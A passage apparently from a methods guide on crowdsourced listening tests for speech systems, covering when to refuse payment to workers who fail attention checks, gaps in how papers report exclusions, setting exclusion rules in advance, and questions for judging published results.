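The main argument for refusing payment is that it deters cheating. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, for example, workers who were almost sure of being paid found fewer mistakes. Paying for everything also makes approval ratings less useful to other requesters.

The argument against refusing payment is that requesters make mistakes and workers suffer for them. If the requester in the earlier example refused to pay everyone who failed the strict rule, 16 of the 30 unpaid workers would be honest. On a $2 task, those 16 would lose $32 in total, and the rejections could shut them out of future work. Buchholz and Latorre advise requesters to use their measures of position bias and deviation only for exclusion. This is sensible because a worker can disagree with the crowd or favour the second clip without cheating.

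A requester can keep much of the deterrent by refusing payment only to workers who fail at least three of the four checks. This rule would deny payment to about five of the 15 cheats but only about one in 2,000 honest workers. A cheat would have a 31% chance of losing the payment. In the earlier 20-cent listening task, that was enough to deter cheating if a cheat who was caught also lost work worth about two tasks' pay.

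That calculation assumes that an honest worker's mistakes are independent. An honest worker with a broken earphone might fail every spoken check, so the requester should look at the rest of the submission and contact the worker before rejecting it. When someone failed one of the three checks in *The Base Rate Study*, a survey about violent extremism, the researchers also looked at the time taken, the pattern of answers and the other checks before deciding whether to reject the submission. They rejected 42 submissions and ended up with 2,108 participants.

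Recent studies have handled payment differently. In the first experiment of *Hey, guess what* (October 2026), eight of the nine people who failed the attention checks received payment because their submissions were approved automatically. In the second experiment, the researchers rejected 19 submissions. They paid another 35 people who passed only four of the six checks, but excluded their answers and recruited replacements. *SpeechSplice* (November 2026) reported paying for every submission it analysed, but none of its listeners met the exclusion criteria, so this doesn't show how the researchers would have handled cheating.

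Requesters who pay the people they exclude need to budget for replacements. With the mix of workers in the earlier example, getting 100 usable workers would mean recruiting about 113 under the lenient rule and 143 under the strict one. Turkopticon's *Basics of how to be a good requester* recommends stating the expected pay clearly at the start and making sure it matches the amount posted. It would be fair to tell workers then why they might not be paid.

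### What papers leave out

Many papers don't report enough for a reader to judge any of these decisions. Chiang and colleagues examined 80 speech synthesis papers from the 2022 Interspeech conference, all of which used MOS tests.

| Missing information | Papers, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| How many clips each person rated | 72 |
| Where the listeners were | 71 |
| How the researchers qualified workers or handled invalid answers | 68 |
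| Which platform they used for recruitment | 62 |
| What instructions they gave | 51 |
| How many people rated each clip | 51 |
| Whether the listeners were native speakers | 49 |

Some of the 62 papers that named no platform may have used colleagues or laboratory volunteers instead. Readers also can't tell whether a paper that doesn't mention invalid answers removed any.

Reporting was patchy in crowdsourcing research more generally. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 171 papers published between 2013 and mid-2020. About 90% gave the number of participants and 64% gave their criteria for rejecting contributions. But only 22% to 32% reported how much data they discarded or how many participants they excluded, and 10% reported how many dropped out. Of the papers that used gold questions, 29% explained how they set them up.

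Ramírez and colleagues turned their list of 39 details into a checklist for authors, but did not test whether using it makes results easier to reproduce. One researcher they interviewed thought a paper covering about 30% of the items would probably still get published.

In their 2025 guide, Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to report less. The minimum is the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, along with the statistical test, the question and the rating scale. They also ask for a description of the listeners and mention that online listeners may need screening. But researchers could meet the minimum without reporting how many people they excluded or what they paid them.

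### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Before collecting data, the requester should write down who may take part, which checks they will face, how many mistakes lead to exclusion, what would justify refusing payment, and which analysis is the main one. Otherwise it's too easy to try several exclusion rules and keep the one that gives the best result. If there is no real difference between two systems, five independent analyses at the 5% significance level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. Analyses that apply five different exclusion rules to the same answers are not independent, so the risk is lower, but still above 5%.

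*SpeechSplice* set its exclusion criteria for the paired comparison tests beforehand. It would have excluded any listener who failed more than one of the three check trials, gave the same answer throughout, or completed less than 90% of the test.

The published account can be short. For the lenient rule in the earlier example, it might read:

"We recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom through Prolific, all with approval rates of at least 95%. Of the 104 who started, 100 finished. We gave each person four attention checks, which are listed in the appendix. We excluded all answers from the 11 people who failed two or more, following a rule we had set in advance. We paid everyone who finished $2 for about ten minutes' work, except five people who failed at least three checks and gave no explanation when asked. Listeners preferred system A in 58.5% of comparisons before exclusion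 and 59.5% after."

Siritzky and colleagues also recommend running the analysis with and without the excluded people. If system A wins both times, the exclusions have little effect on the conclusion. If it wins only after exclusion, the reader needs to know who was removed and why. Publishing the individual ratings, with workers' identifiers removed, lets other researchers try different rules.

### Questions to ask about a published result

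- Who gave the ratings, and do they resemble the people who will use the system?
- What exactly did the requester ask them, and how many people rated each system?
- Could someone have passed the checks without listening or reading?
- Could a careful person have failed them, for example because of a phone screen, an unfamiliar accent or a poor earphone?
- How many people started, dropped out and were excluded? A paper that gives only the final number may be hiding a large loss.
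- Did the researchers choose the exclusion rule before they saw the results?
- What did the work pay per hour, and did the excluded workers get paid?
- Does the same system win when the excluded answers go back in?
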